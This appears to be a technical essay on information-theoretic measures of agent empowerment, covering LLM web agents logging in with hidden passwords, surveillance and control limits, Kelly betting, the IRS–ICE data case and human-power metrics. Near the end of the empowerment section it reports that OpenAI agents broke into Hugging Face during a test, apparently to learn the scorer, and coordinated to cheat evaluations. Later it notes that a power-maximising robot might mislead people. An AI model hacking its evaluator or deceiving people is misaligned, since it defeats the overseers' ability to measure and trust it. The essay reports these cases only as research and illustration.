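S₊ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues contrast effective empowerment with potential empowerment, the usual capacity. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues explain that potential empowerment rates a state, while effective empowerment rates a set of policies from that state. Effective empowerment measures the influence an agent exerts, whether or not the agent intends the result, and doesn't count effective options as its name might suggest.

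Effective empowerment, like the actual empowerment that Wilson and colleagues describe, is zero for an agent that always does the same thing, so learning can lower it. Suppose a website accepts one of 10,000 possible PINs and allows a single attempt. An agent that always wants to log in has 0.0015 bits of effective empowerment if it guesses at random, but zero once it knows the PIN, because it then always enters that PIN.

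Effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the agent's next action. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this limit to train a writing assistant. The assistant learns to fill in predictable text, because a person who typed it would have little influence on what follows.

Learning the PIN has the opposite effect on an agent with varied goals. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent should log in or stay out. Its effective empowerment is 0.0008 bits before it learns the PIN and one bit afterwards, while its state-based empowerment is one bit throughout. Effective empowerment can therefore reflect what an agent knows even when the researcher calculates it from the true state, because an agent that knows the PIN behaves differently.

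This works only if the researcher leaves the goal out of the state. Anyone who knows both the goal and the PIN can predict what the informed agent will do, so the figure returns to zero. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) predicts that agents with greater mastery of their environment will have higher effective empowerment. That is true of the agent with two goals but not of the agent with one. Song and colleagues gave their agents random goals in games and added randomly generated tasks on the web, which made the recorded behaviour more varied.

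They also adapt a theorem that connects effective empowerment with success. For an agent that looks far enough ahead,

√E_eff ≤ (β/e) · J

Here J is the agent's average reward over many goals, including a bonus for varied behaviour, and β is how strongly the agent favours actions with higher expected reward. The theorem implies that an agent with high effective empowerment must also do well on average, but not the reverse. It assumes that the probability of the agent choosing a sequence of actions rises exponentially with the reward the sequence would actually bring. An agent that wants to log in would then favour the correct PIN over the other 9,999 even if it had never seen the PIN. This assumption removes the difference between the two agents at the login page, which is that only one of them knows the PIN.

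### Estimating influence from text

When an agent visits the same few states repeatedly, a researcher can count how often each action led to each later state and calculate the mutual information from the counts. This doesn't work for web pages, because two pages rarely have exactly the same text.

EELMA first uses a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Song and colleagues use an existing embedding model and add a layer that reduces each list to 32 numbers. They then train the system on examples that each contain a state, the action the agent took there and a state it reached later.

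The training is contrastive, which means that the system learns to tell the true later state from false ones. In each round it sees 256 examples and must match each starting state with its own later state. One predictor uses only the starting state, while another also uses the action. If the second predictor does better, the action must carry information about what happened later. The difference between their scores approximates

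log₂ [p(s₊ | s, a) / p(s₊ | s)]

The estimate of effective empowerment is the average of this quantity over all the examples. If the owner of the lamp with two working buttons presses them at random, learning that she pressed "on" doubles the probability that the lamp is lit. The logarithm of 2 is one bit, which is the right answer.

A contrastive predictor of this kind gives a lower bound on mutual information, and the bound gets tighter as the predictor improves. EELMA subtracts one such bound from another. The result can be too low or too high, because underestimating the subtracted quantity raises the difference.

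### How accurate the estimates are

Song and colleagues checked EELMA against direct counts in two text games. In Gridworld, an agent moves itself and some boxes around a small grid. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between three rods. They also had another language model vary the wording of each state's description, to test whether EELMA could still recognise the state.

| Mean effective empowerment (bits) | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
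|---|---|---|
| Direct count | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| Direct count, reworded states | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, reworded states | 0.155 | 0.025 |

With the original descriptions, EELMA's average was 11% too high in Gridworld and 24% too low in the Tower of Hanoi. The direct count failed when the states were reworded, because it treats every new sentence as a new state. EELMA still worked well in the reworded Gridworld, but in the Tower of Hanoi its estimate fell to less than a tenth of the correct value. Errors for individual states can be larger than the error in the average. In the reworded Gridworld, the typical error was between 0.03 and 0.05 bits, depending on the embedding model, or at least a quarter of the mean.

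EELMA still estimated empowerment much better than a language model asked to do so directly. When Song and colleagues gave the model the definition of empowerment and a summary of the agent's moves, its scores were 10 to 25 times too high.

Song and colleagues had no direct count to check their estimates against on the web, so they compared the estimates with how well agents performed. They used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. Across 16 combinations of model and site, effective empowerment had a modest rank correlation of 0.39 with reward. Of five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages an agent visited, the best reached only 0.16.

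The reward in this comparison is higher for agents that finish quickly, so it differs from the success rate. On the forum, OpenAI's o3 model completed 17% of its tasks and the smaller GPT-4o-mini completed 5%. Their estimated effective empowerment was almost the same, 0.39 bits for o3 and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini.

### The hidden password page

In the ordinary version of WebArena, a script logs the agent in before it starts. For their authentication study, Song and colleagues removed this step from the shop's administration site. The agent had to find a username and password on a page they call hidden, enter them in the login form, and then continue with its tasks. However, the general instructions they publish for their web agents include the page's address. If the agent received those instructions in this study too, it had to visit a given address rather than discover the page.

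GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, logged in on 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step. Without any memory, it failed on all 20 runs. GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182 of its runs, even with one step of memory.

The agents with and without memory had the same physical options, since the website would have accepted the same characters from either. But the password was no longer on the screen when the agent reached the login form, so only an agent that remembered it could use it on purpose, as in the maze with the cue behind the start.

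One step of memory is very little for this task. In their text games, Song and colleagues gave the agent memory by showing it its earlier responses. If they did the same here, the agent saw only its previous response, so it had to write the password into its response as it left the hidden page and again as it typed the username. This may explain why it entered the correct username in 458 of 480 attempts but the correct password in only 244 of 509.

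Memory also helped in the games, where the agent could always see the whole state. In the Tower of Hanoi, effective empowerment rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits as the agent's memory grew from zero to three previous steps. Asking the agent to reason before acting had a larger effect. Without that instruction, its effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. In these games, memory and reasoning changed how well the agent used the moves it already had, without revealing any hidden facts. This affects effective empowerment but not state-based empowerment.

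### Scores for typing a username and a password

The agent's action scored 0.268 bits on average when it typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. These averages weight each run equally, however many times the agent tried to log in. A score of 0.268 bits corresponds to a ratio of 1.2, so after a valid entry, the page the agent later reached was typically about 20% more likely than it was given the starting page alone.

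Mutual information can't be negative, and neither can the true value for a single action once it is averaged over everything that might follow. That average is the D(a) of the Blahut–Arimoto update. The negative score for typing a wrong password is therefore an error in the estimate, which Song and colleagues attribute to limited data and the approximations in their method.

Their appendix separates usernames from passwords and averages over every entry:

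| What the agent typed | Entries | Mean score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 |
| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 |

The gap between valid and invalid passwords is 0.36 bits and statistically significant, while the gap for usernames is 0.28 bits and not significant (p = 0.32). In the first version of the paper, Song and colleagues suggested that the password matters more because a correct username is useless without the right password. In the later version, they instead cite the small number of invalid usernames, which is the safer explanation because there were only 22.

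The first explanation also doesn't account for why valid usernames score more than twice as high as valid passwords, even though nobody can log in with a username alone. The difference makes sense if the score measures how much an action changes the forecast of what the agent will do next. An agent that types the correct username is probably about to log in. By the time it types the password, a login is already likely, so the password changes the forecast less.

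The difference between usernames and passwords also exaggerates the overall gap between valid and invalid entries. Across all entries, valid ones average 0.365 bits and invalid ones −0.127, a gap of 0.49 bits, which is larger than the gap for either usernames or passwords alone. Usernames score higher in general, and they make up 65% of the valid entries but only 8% of the invalid ones. At least 0.13 bits of the gap therefore comes from whether the agent typed a username or a password rather than from whether the entry was valid. Averaging within each run first may not remove this problem.

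### Knowing a password and being logged in

"Having" a credential can mean knowing a password, holding a permission that a system recognises, or being logged in. Only the first is purely a matter of what the agent knows.

A permission is a fact about the system, such as a record on the shop's server that a certain account may change prices. If the account's owner forgets her password, she keeps the permission but can't use it until she recovers the password. A former employee who still remembers his password after the shop has closed his account has the knowledge without the permission.

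Being logged in is a fact about the current session. After the server accepts a password, it treats further requests from that browser as coming from the account's owner. Someone who sits down at a colleague's unlocked computer is logged in without knowing any password, and an agent in the ordinary version of WebArena is in the same position.

These differences affect when empowerment rises. Suppose a site has four public pages, including the login page, and 60 pages for administrators. An agent on the login page can stay there or open another public page with one action. Reaching an administrators' page takes three actions: (1) typing the username, (2) typing the password and submitting the form, and (3) clicking on the page. Once logged in, the agent can reach any page with one action. The outcome variable is the page it ends on, and the password is too long to guess.

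| Empowerment (bits) | Password unknown | Password known | Logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based, one action | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Belief-state, one action | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| State-based, three actions | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Belief-state, three actions | 2 | 6 | 6 |

With a horizon of one action, both measures rise when the agent logs in, because the server's state has changed and the same click now leads somewhere else. With a horizon of three actions, state-based empowerment never rises, as in the safe example. Belief-state empowerment rises as soon as the agent learns the password and does not rise again when the agent logs in.

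Taking a physical key card gives an agent a new physical option, because the same hand movements won't open the door without the card. State-based empowerment therefore rises if the horizon is too short for the agent to fetch the card. Reading a password from a note adds no physical option, even if the password opens the same door.

### Whether reading the password would register

In the authentication study, Song and colleagues publish average scores for typing usernames and passwords but not for opening the page that contains them. A higher score for typing doesn't show that EELMA detects knowledge, because a valid entry can submit the login form and so change the server's state. State-based empowerment with a short horizon would also rise at the login.

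Opening that page might well score high. EELMA's score depends on what happens some time after an action, and an agent that has read the password is more likely to reach the administration panel later. If the agent always logged in after reading the password, and the description of its state showed that it had read the password, then typing it would be predictable and would score zero, with all of the credit going to an earlier step.

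Whether the estimator can detect that the agent has read the password depends on what counts as the state. The login page looks the same whether or not the agent knows the password, so a researcher who used only the page's text as the state would average over the two cases. Song and colleagues also recorded the agent's reasoning, where it may have written the password down. If it did, including that reasoning in the state would let the estimator separate the two cases.

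A more direct test would compare three groups of agents on the same site. The first would not know the password, the second would know it but not have used it, and the third would be logged in without having seen it. If effective empowerment were higher in the second group than in the first before any agent typed anything, EELMA would be measuring the knowledge itself. The third group would show how much empowerment comes from being logged in. The agents would need varied goals, since an agent whose only goal is to log in becomes more predictable once it knows how.

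Song and colleagues suggest that EELMA could help monitor agents for events such as gaining administrator privileges, without anyone having to list those events in advance. But EELMA learns from records of past behaviour, and in this study GPT-4o logged in on three runs out of four, which provided many examples. A monitor would often have to recognise the first time any agent used a stolen password on a particular site. It would also be more useful if it raised an alarm when the agent read the password, while there was still time to change it.

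### Influence that doesn't help the agent

An agent can have varied effects on its surroundings without achieving much. On the WebArena forum, a copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test site in 43 of 106 runs. More than half of the outside pages it visited were on the real Reddit. Song and colleagues interpret this mainly as confusion between the copy and the original. An estimator still counts a page on the wrong website as a distinct outcome of the agent's action.

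A similar problem arose in τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which agents use software tools to help simulated customers. In the retail tasks, smaller models made many different invalid requests and almost never succeeded. Song and colleagues call this a failure case and advise caution about the estimates when agents perform this badly. If each invalid request produces a different error message, the messages show what the agent did, just as the digits on the safe's display did.

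Song and colleagues acknowledge that more options don't always mean more power, since one good job offer can be worth more in a negotiation than several poor ones. They also say that empowerment doesn't capture indirect power, such as influence over what other agents believe and decide.

Agents may also look for information other than credentials. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)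 that after finding the answers, the agents kept coordinating and turned their attention to the system that would judge them. Unlike a password, knowledge of a scoring system doesn't give an agent permission to act on a server, but it can help the agent choose which actions to take.

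## Surveillance: what observing a system adds to control over it

A camera doesn't give its owner new actions, as logging in to a server does, but it can show which existing actions would work at a given moment. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 1999) proved that the information a controller gathers about a system limits how much more predictable it can make that system than a controller that acts without observing it.

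Touchette and Lloyd measure control by how much entropy the controller removes. A thermostat, for example, takes a room that might be anywhere between 10 and 30 degrees and keeps it near 20. They describe limiting entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control, since a broken thermostat that always keeps the room at 35 degrees removes just as much.

### The limit and its proof

Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the controller's action. The entropy removed is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). An open-loop controller chooses C independently of X, while a closed-loop controller has a sensor, so C can depend on X. The theorem is

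ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the entropy that a controller with a sensor removes. ΔH_open is the most entropy that any one fixed action could remove from any starting distribution. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, and it cannot exceed the information the sensor picks up.

The proof treats a controller with a sensor as a collection of controllers without one. Among the occasions when the controller chooses a particular action c, the system's starting state has the distribution p(x | c). On those occasions c is simply a fixed action, so it removes at most ΔH_open:

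H(X′ | c) ≥ H(X | c) − ΔH_open

The same holds on average over all the actions:

H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_open

Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C). Therefore

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X | C) + ΔH_open = I(X; C) + ΔH_open

This proof comes from *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd first released in 2001. Their original proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as a closed whole whose total entropy never changes. The longer paper also clarifies that ΔH_open must cover every starting distribution, not just the actual one.

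For example, a marble is equally likely to be in any of four cups, so its position has two bits of entropy. The left lever tips cups 1 and 2 into a tray, the right lever tips cups 3 and 4 into the same tray, and the agent may pull one lever. If it pulls blindly, the marble lands in the tray half the time, which reduces the entropy by 0.5 bits, to 1.5. A sensor that shows which pair of cups holds the marble supplies one bit of information. With it, the agent always gets the marble into the tray, which removes both bits of entropy.

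One bit of information has therefore gained the agent 1.5 bits over what it could do blindly in the same situation. The theorem still holds because it compares the agent with the best that blind control could do from any starting distribution, and a lever could blindly remove up to 1.585 bits from a marble that was equally likely to start in either of that lever's cups or in the tray. The common summary that a bit of information is worth at most one bit of control is true only under that comparison.

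### A lamp in the cellar

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a hidden bit that the controller can flip or leave alone. A household version is a cellar lamp with a switch upstairs that toggles it. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the agent may flip the switch once or leave it alone.

State-based empowerment over the lamp is one bit, because from either starting state one choice leaves the lamp lit and the other leaves it dark. Putting a camera in the cellar doesn't change this.

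Belief-state empowerment is zero without a camera, because the lamp ends up lit with probability one half whatever the agent does. If the agent has a camera that shows the wrong state with probability e, choosing whether to flip the switch is like choosing between the two arms of the T-maze after an unreliable cue. The capacity is again 1 − h(e), where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. At e = 0.11, the capacity is 0.5 bits.

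Suppose an agent wants the lamp dark and flips the switch whenever the camera shows light. The lamp ends up lit only when the camera was wrong, so h(e) of the original one bit of entropy remains and the agent has removed 1 − h(e) bits. A fixed action could remove no entropy, since flipping the switch only swaps the two states. The camera supplies 1 − h(e) bits of information, so the agent reaches the theorem's limit.

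| Camera wrong | Chance of setting the lamp as wanted | Belief-state empowerment (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | State-based empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 45% | 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 11% | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A weak sensor can improve control more than its information in bits suggests. A camera that is right 55% of the time supplies less than a hundredth of a bit, yet it raises the agent's attainment from 0.5 to 0.55. For weak sensors in this example, the gain in attainment grows roughly with the square root of the information. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, report a similar limit for a device that pushes microscopic particles in one direction by switching a force on and off. The extra flow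 of particles from using a sensor is at most proportional to the square root of the information, while the extra power is at most proportional to the information itself. The value of a bit of information from surveillance therefore depends on which outcome one measures.

### Where the measures part

Belief-state empowerment and the entropy removed agree in the table only because the lamp is equally likely to be lit or dark. If it is lit one time in four, the same camera supplies 0.39 bits of information, and average belief-state empowerment rises by that amount, from 0.19 to 0.58 bits. But an agent that uses the camera's reading to keep the lamp dark removes only 0.31 bits of entropy.

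The difference arises because the camera's two readings are no longer equally reliable. It is right 96% of the time when it shows darkness but only 73% of the time when it shows light. The lamp is therefore more likely to end up dark after the agent leaves the switch alone than after it flips the switch. Knowing which action the agent took would help someone predict the lamp, but the theorem counts only the entropy that remains without that knowledge.

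The theorem sets an upper limit, which an agent may not be able to reach. If someone cuts the wire between the switch and the lamp, a perfect camera still supplies one bit of information, but the agent can't use it, and all three measures are zero.

Surveillance doesn't always add control. If the upstairs switch had separate buttons labeled "on" and "off", the agent could set the lamp as it liked without seeing it. Its belief-state empowerment would be one bit even without a camera, so adding one wouldn't increase it. The camera matters for the original switch because the right action depends on a state the agent can't otherwise see. A practical test of whether access to surveillance adds to an institution's power is whether any reading would lead the institution to choose a different action, and whether that action would work.

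### Watching over time

A safe's combination stays useful until someone changes it, but a picture of the cellar may soon be out of date. If faulty wiring reverses the lamp with probability 0.2 each hour, an agent that looks once and acts immediately has one bit of belief-state empowerment. If it waits before acting, it has 0.28 bits after one hour, 0.10 after two, and 0.004 after five. State-based empowerment is one bit however long the agent waits. A live camera keeps belief-state empowerment at one bit too, because the agent can look again just before it acts.

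However, repeated looks aren't all equally useful. Cao and Feito explain that when a controller acts repeatedly, only information that its earlier actions don't already imply removes further entropy. If a lamp stays as the agent set it, a second look through a perfect camera adds no information. Each hourly look at the lamp with faulty wiring supplies 0.72 new bits, the uncertainty that built up since the previous look.

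Touchette and Lloyd tested this idea on the logistic map, a simple equation that behaves chaotically:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

A small uncertainty about x grows at each step, on average by a factor of about 1.5 when r is 3.78. The controller could change r only slightly, and the uncertainty grew under nearly all the values it used. ΔH_open is therefore negative, about −0.59 bits, so the controller needs at least 0.59 bits of new information at each step just to keep x from spreading out.

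In the longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 controlled runs for each setting and measured how far x strayed from its target. With a sensor that reported only which small interval x was in, the controller came close to the theoretical limit. With a sensor that reported x with random noise, x strayed clearly further than the limit required, because the same state could produce different readings and therefore different control actions. A controller may therefore fall short of the limit because of the kind of error its sensor makes, as well as the amount of information the sensor supplies.

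### A gambler with a private wire

Information can also be valuable to someone who has no influence over what he observes. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before anyone else hears them. The teams are evenly matched, and he can still bet at even odds. The wire is noisy, so each tip is wrong with probability e.

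If the gambler bets everything each time, one wrong tip ruins him. Kelly had him bet a fixed fraction f of his money instead. A correct tip multiplies his money by 1 + f and a wrong one by 1 − f, so over many bets his money grows at a rate of

G = (1 − e) log₂(1 + f) + e log₂(1 − f)

doublings per bet. The best fraction is f = 1 − 2e, and putting it into the formula gives

G = 1 − h(e)

This is the same expression as for the lamp. If 11% of the tips are wrong, the gambler should bet 78% of his money each time, and his money then doubles on average every two bets. Over twenty bets that is ten doublings, or about 1,000 times his starting money. His actual result depends on how many of the twenty tips are wrong. With two wrong, the most likely number, he ends with about 1,560 times his starting money, and with three, about 190 times.

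Betting everything would give a higher average, about 100,000 times the stake. But that average comes entirely from the one case in ten in which all 20 tips are right, and in the other nine he loses everything. Kelly showed that in an endless game, a gambler who bets the best fraction will eventually overtake one who bets any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

The gambler has no empowerment over the baseball games, with or without the wire, but the wire improves his control over his own money. A state-based calculation would not show this improvement either. Every game has a winning bet, so a calculation from the true results would imply that any spectator could double his money every time.

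The value of the tips also depends on what the gambler can do with them. Kelly considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar each week, which with the same tips earns him an average profit of 78 cents. His money grows linearly instead of exponentially, although his information is just as good.

Kelly's result holds only if the gambler can still bet at the original odds. Kelly notes that when an outcome pays too well, extra betting on it tends to bring the odds down. A bookmaker who knew about the wire might also refuse the bets, so an informed agent has one reason to keep its information secret.

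### When the observed system reacts

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem takes the starting distribution, the sensor and the effects of each action as given. A lamp doesn't react to a camera, but people who know they are being watched may change all three. They may hide, which makes the sensor worse, or obey, which can give the observer more control than the information alone would allow.

A recent case from the United States shows people hiding. In April 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, agreed to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people. According to FedScoop's *IRS official says agency improperly shared some taxpayer data with ICE*, ICE asked for 1.28 million taxpayer records that June. The IRS used a script to check ICE's list against its records, found 47,289 matches and sent them to ICE in August.

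ICE gained a last known address for each of these people. Its officers could already drive to any house in the country, so the addresses added no physical options. But to find a particular person on purpose, an officer has to know which house to visit, just as the woman at the safe has to know which code to enter. The addresses gave ICE new effective options where its own information was missing or out of date. Where ICE already had the right address, the tax record only confirmed it. These figures count the addresses ICE received, not how often it acted on them.

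The automated matching also accepted some incomplete or inaccurate addresses as valid, according to an inspector general's report described in the Los Angeles Times' *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* (2026). In a sworn declaration summarised by FedScoop, an IRS official said that the agency may have supplied addresses even where ICE's own entry was incomplete, and estimated that this affected less than 5% of the matches. ICE probably learned most in these cases, because it had little information beforehand. They are also the cases in which the IRS acknowledged breaking the terms of the agreement.

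Many immigrants without legal status had filed tax returns for years, partly hoping that a record of paying taxes would one day help them stay. Some stopped after the agreement. Angela Gutierrez, who prepares tax returns in McFarland and Delano, California, told 23ABC's *Tax Season 2026* (2026) that she had lost about a third of her clients, all of them undocumented. Some had called to say they didn't want to give the government their address.

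Jordan and Duehren report a larger change at a free tax clinic in Los Angeles in *Muchos migrantes en EU temen declarar impuestos*. People who file with the number that the IRS gives to those without a Social Security number made up 10% of its clients in 2026, compared with about a third in earlier years. If the number of other clients stayed the same, nearly four in five of these filers stayed away. Jordan and Duehren also describe a couple from Central America who had filed every year for more than a decade and still went to the clinic, despite fearing that the government would come looking for them.

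Both figures come from single offices, and clients may have gone elsewhere or left the country. Nationally, filings in early March were almost 2% lower than a year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This year, tax season brings more than just money woes for immigrants* (2026). A former Treasury official thought fear among undocumented immigrants was a likely reason, but the total covers all taxpayers and can't show who stopped filing or why. The local reports are better evidence of the motive, since they include people's own explanations, but they don't show how common it was.

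The lamp example shows the effect on the sensor. If an agent relies on the owners of many cellars to report whether their lamps are lit, and the reports are wrong 11% of the time, it has 0.5 bits of belief-state empowerment over each lamp. If a third of the owners stop reporting, it has none over their lamps, and its average falls to 0.33 bits. State-based empowerment is still one bit per lamp. Similarly, tax records become less reliable for locating people when those ICE wants to find stop filing, though the addresses ICE already holds remain useful until people move.

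According to Jordan and Duehren, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, projected that the response would also cost the IRS about $300 billion in tax revenue over ten years. Giving one agency more information about these people thus made it harder for another to track and tax their income. Not filing can hurt the immigrants too, since immigration applications often include questions about tax history.

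In November 2025, before the 2026 tax season began, a federal judge blocked the IRS from sharing addresses with ICE. A three-judge appeals panel unanimously upheld that decision on 8 September 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). According to MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026), the ruling covers this procedure and still allows the IRS to share data for criminal investigations that meet the law's requirements.

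The people who stayed away in spring 2026 were therefore withholding their addresses while the IRS was under orders not to pass them on. Their caution was understandable, since a higher court might have lifted the block and the IRS had already shared some records improperly. But their decision depended on what they believed ICE could see as well as on what it could actually see.

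## False beliefs: a control panel with swapped labels

The immigrants who avoided filing acted on what they believed the government could see. People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. Suppose a drinks machine has four buttons, which dispense coffee, tea, cocoa and soup, and each customer may press one. Someone cleaned the control panel and put every label back on the wrong button. Anna can't read the labels and has no idea which button does what. Ben installed the machine and knows what each button does, so he ignores the labels. Clara is certain the labels are right.

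| Customer | State-based empowerment (bits) | Belief-state empowerment (bits) | Chance of getting the drink they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Clara | 2 | 2 | 0 |

As far as Anna knows, each button gives each drink with probability 1/4, so her choice makes no difference and her belief-state empowerment is zero. Clara believes in one particular wiring, in which every button gives a different drink. The real wiring is different and she never gets the drink she wants, but her belief-state empowerment is 2 bits, the same as Ben's. Belief-state empowerment measures the control an agent believes it has, which Wilson and colleagues call subjective empowerment, so it reflects the agent's ignorance but not its errors.

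Correcting an error can even lower belief-state empowerment. If someone tells Clara that every label is wrong, she can rule out one drink for each button, and the other three are equally likely. Her chance of getting the drink she wants rises from zero to 1/3, but her belief-state empowerment falls from 2 bits to log₂ 4 − log₂ 3, or about 0.415 bits.

Suppose the cleaner had put the labels back at random. On average, one label in four would be right, so a customer who trusted them would get the right drink as often as Anna, even though their belief-state empowerment would differ by 2 bits. Anna would also do better with more presses, because she can try the buttons in turn and will find her drink by the fourth press. Clara gave the wrong drink a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't define what she should believe after getting it.

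### Counting the goals a person can reach

To register Clara's error, a measure has to compare what she gets with what she wanted. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that does this. They want AI systems to increase human power without having to guess what anyone's goals are. Their formula for the power of a person h in state s is

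W_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g V_h(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals the person might have, and V_h(s, g) is the person's attainment of goal g. A person who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, can reach each outcome with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1. With ζ = 1, both sums would be 2.

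At the drinks machine, with ζ = 2, Ben has 2 bits of power. Anna's sum is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, so she has −2 bits. A customer whose machine makes coffee whichever button they press has zero bits. Clara's sum is zero, so her power is minus infinity.

Heitzig and Potham tried to rule out infinite values by requiring every outcome to fulfil at least one possible goal. Clara's case meets this requirement because the machine always gives her some drink. But she never gets the drink she wants, and the requirement guarantees a finite value only if a person's actions have some chance of achieving the goal behind them. A later version of the measure, in Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), also counts the present state as a goal that the person has already attained. If the customers don't mind waiting, this adds 1 to each sum, giving 2.32 bits for Ben, 0.32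 for Anna and zero for Clara.

### How beliefs enter the calculation

In the 2025 version, the robot first calculates how likely the person thinks each action is to achieve the goal, given what the person expects others to do. It then predicts the person's action, allowing for habits and mistakes. Finally, it calculates the probability used in the power formula, which is the probability that this action will actually achieve the goal, given how the robot expects everyone to behave.

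False beliefs about other people therefore lower a person's power. Suppose the buttons ring bells in a kitchen, and a cook makes the drinks. Clara expects coffee when she rings the left bell, but the cook takes it as an order for soup. She believes the left bell will get her coffee with probability 1, while the robot puts the probability at 0.

False beliefs about hidden facts are harder to represent. In Heitzig and Potham's version for people who can't see the whole state, a person acts on a memory of past observations. This version uses the same probabilities for the hidden facts to predict the action and to evaluate the result. If these are Clara's own probabilities for the wiring, the formula gives her 2 bits. If they are accurate probabilities for someone who has seen only unreliable labels, it gives her the same result as Anna. The formula would reflect Clara's error only if the robot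 predicted her action from her beliefs and evaluated the result with the real wiring.

In a related example, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of them, but the robot doesn't know which. If the robot publicly commits to doing A when the person presses button 1 and B when they press button 2, a fully rational person can get either task and has 1 bit of power. If it does A without asking, the person has zero bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons in the same way but keeps the plan secret, the buttons are in effect unlabeled and the person has to guess, so with ζ = 2 their power is log₂(2 × 1/4), or −1 bit. State-based empowerment is 1 bit whether the plan is public or secret.

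The robot therefore has a reason to explain its buttons. To strengthen this incentive, Heitzig and Potham assume that a person expects the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out. They don't claim that people think this way, and in this example averaging over the robot's possible actions instead gives the same figures. In their 2026 paper, they argue that a robot maximising empowerment would have no reason to commit itself, because empowerment doesn't depend on what people believe.

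The measure also allows for slips by people who know what the buttons do. Suppose a person chooses wrongly one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. By the formula in the 2026 paper, one request for confirmation raises the discounted chance of getting the right task from 0.89 to 0.96, and further requests don't help. But asking Clara to confirm her choice wouldn't help, because she pressed the button she meant to press. She would need to see which drink the machine is about to pour.

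### False beliefs that help

A robot that maximises this measure has a reason to correct false beliefs only when they make goals harder to reach. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might mislead people about each other's behaviour if the truth would leave them less able to reach their goals. Suppose two farmers each save water only because they think the other would punish waste, but neither would. Both may reach more of their goals over the years if they keep believing this. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for differences between how people expect one another to behave and how the robot predicts they will.

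In the 2025 paper's one small experiment, a robot in a simulated grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could pass. It did so in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go. But the locked door removed physical options, and the person could see the whole grid, so the experiment doesn't test whether such a robot would inform people or correct their mistakes.

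### What an onlooker can learn about a person's goal

Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues connect this measure of power to empowerment through goal revelation, the mutual information I(G; ξ) between a person's goal G and the sequence of states ξ that follows. Goal revelation measures how much an onlooker could learn about what the person wanted by watching what happened.

At the drinks machine, Ben's goal revelation is 2 bits, because he gets the drink he wanted. Clara's is also 2 bits, because an onlooker who knows how the labels were swapped can infer from her soup that she wanted coffee. If Anna presses a button at random, her goal revelation is 0 bits, because an onlooker can't learn anything about her goal from her drink.

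Their main theorem puts the quantities in order:

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E(s)

To derive B(s), they let the onlooker guess that the person wanted whatever they got. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, so the outcomes must carry information about the goals. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says how much. With N equally likely goals and an error rate of e, goal revelation is at least

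log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

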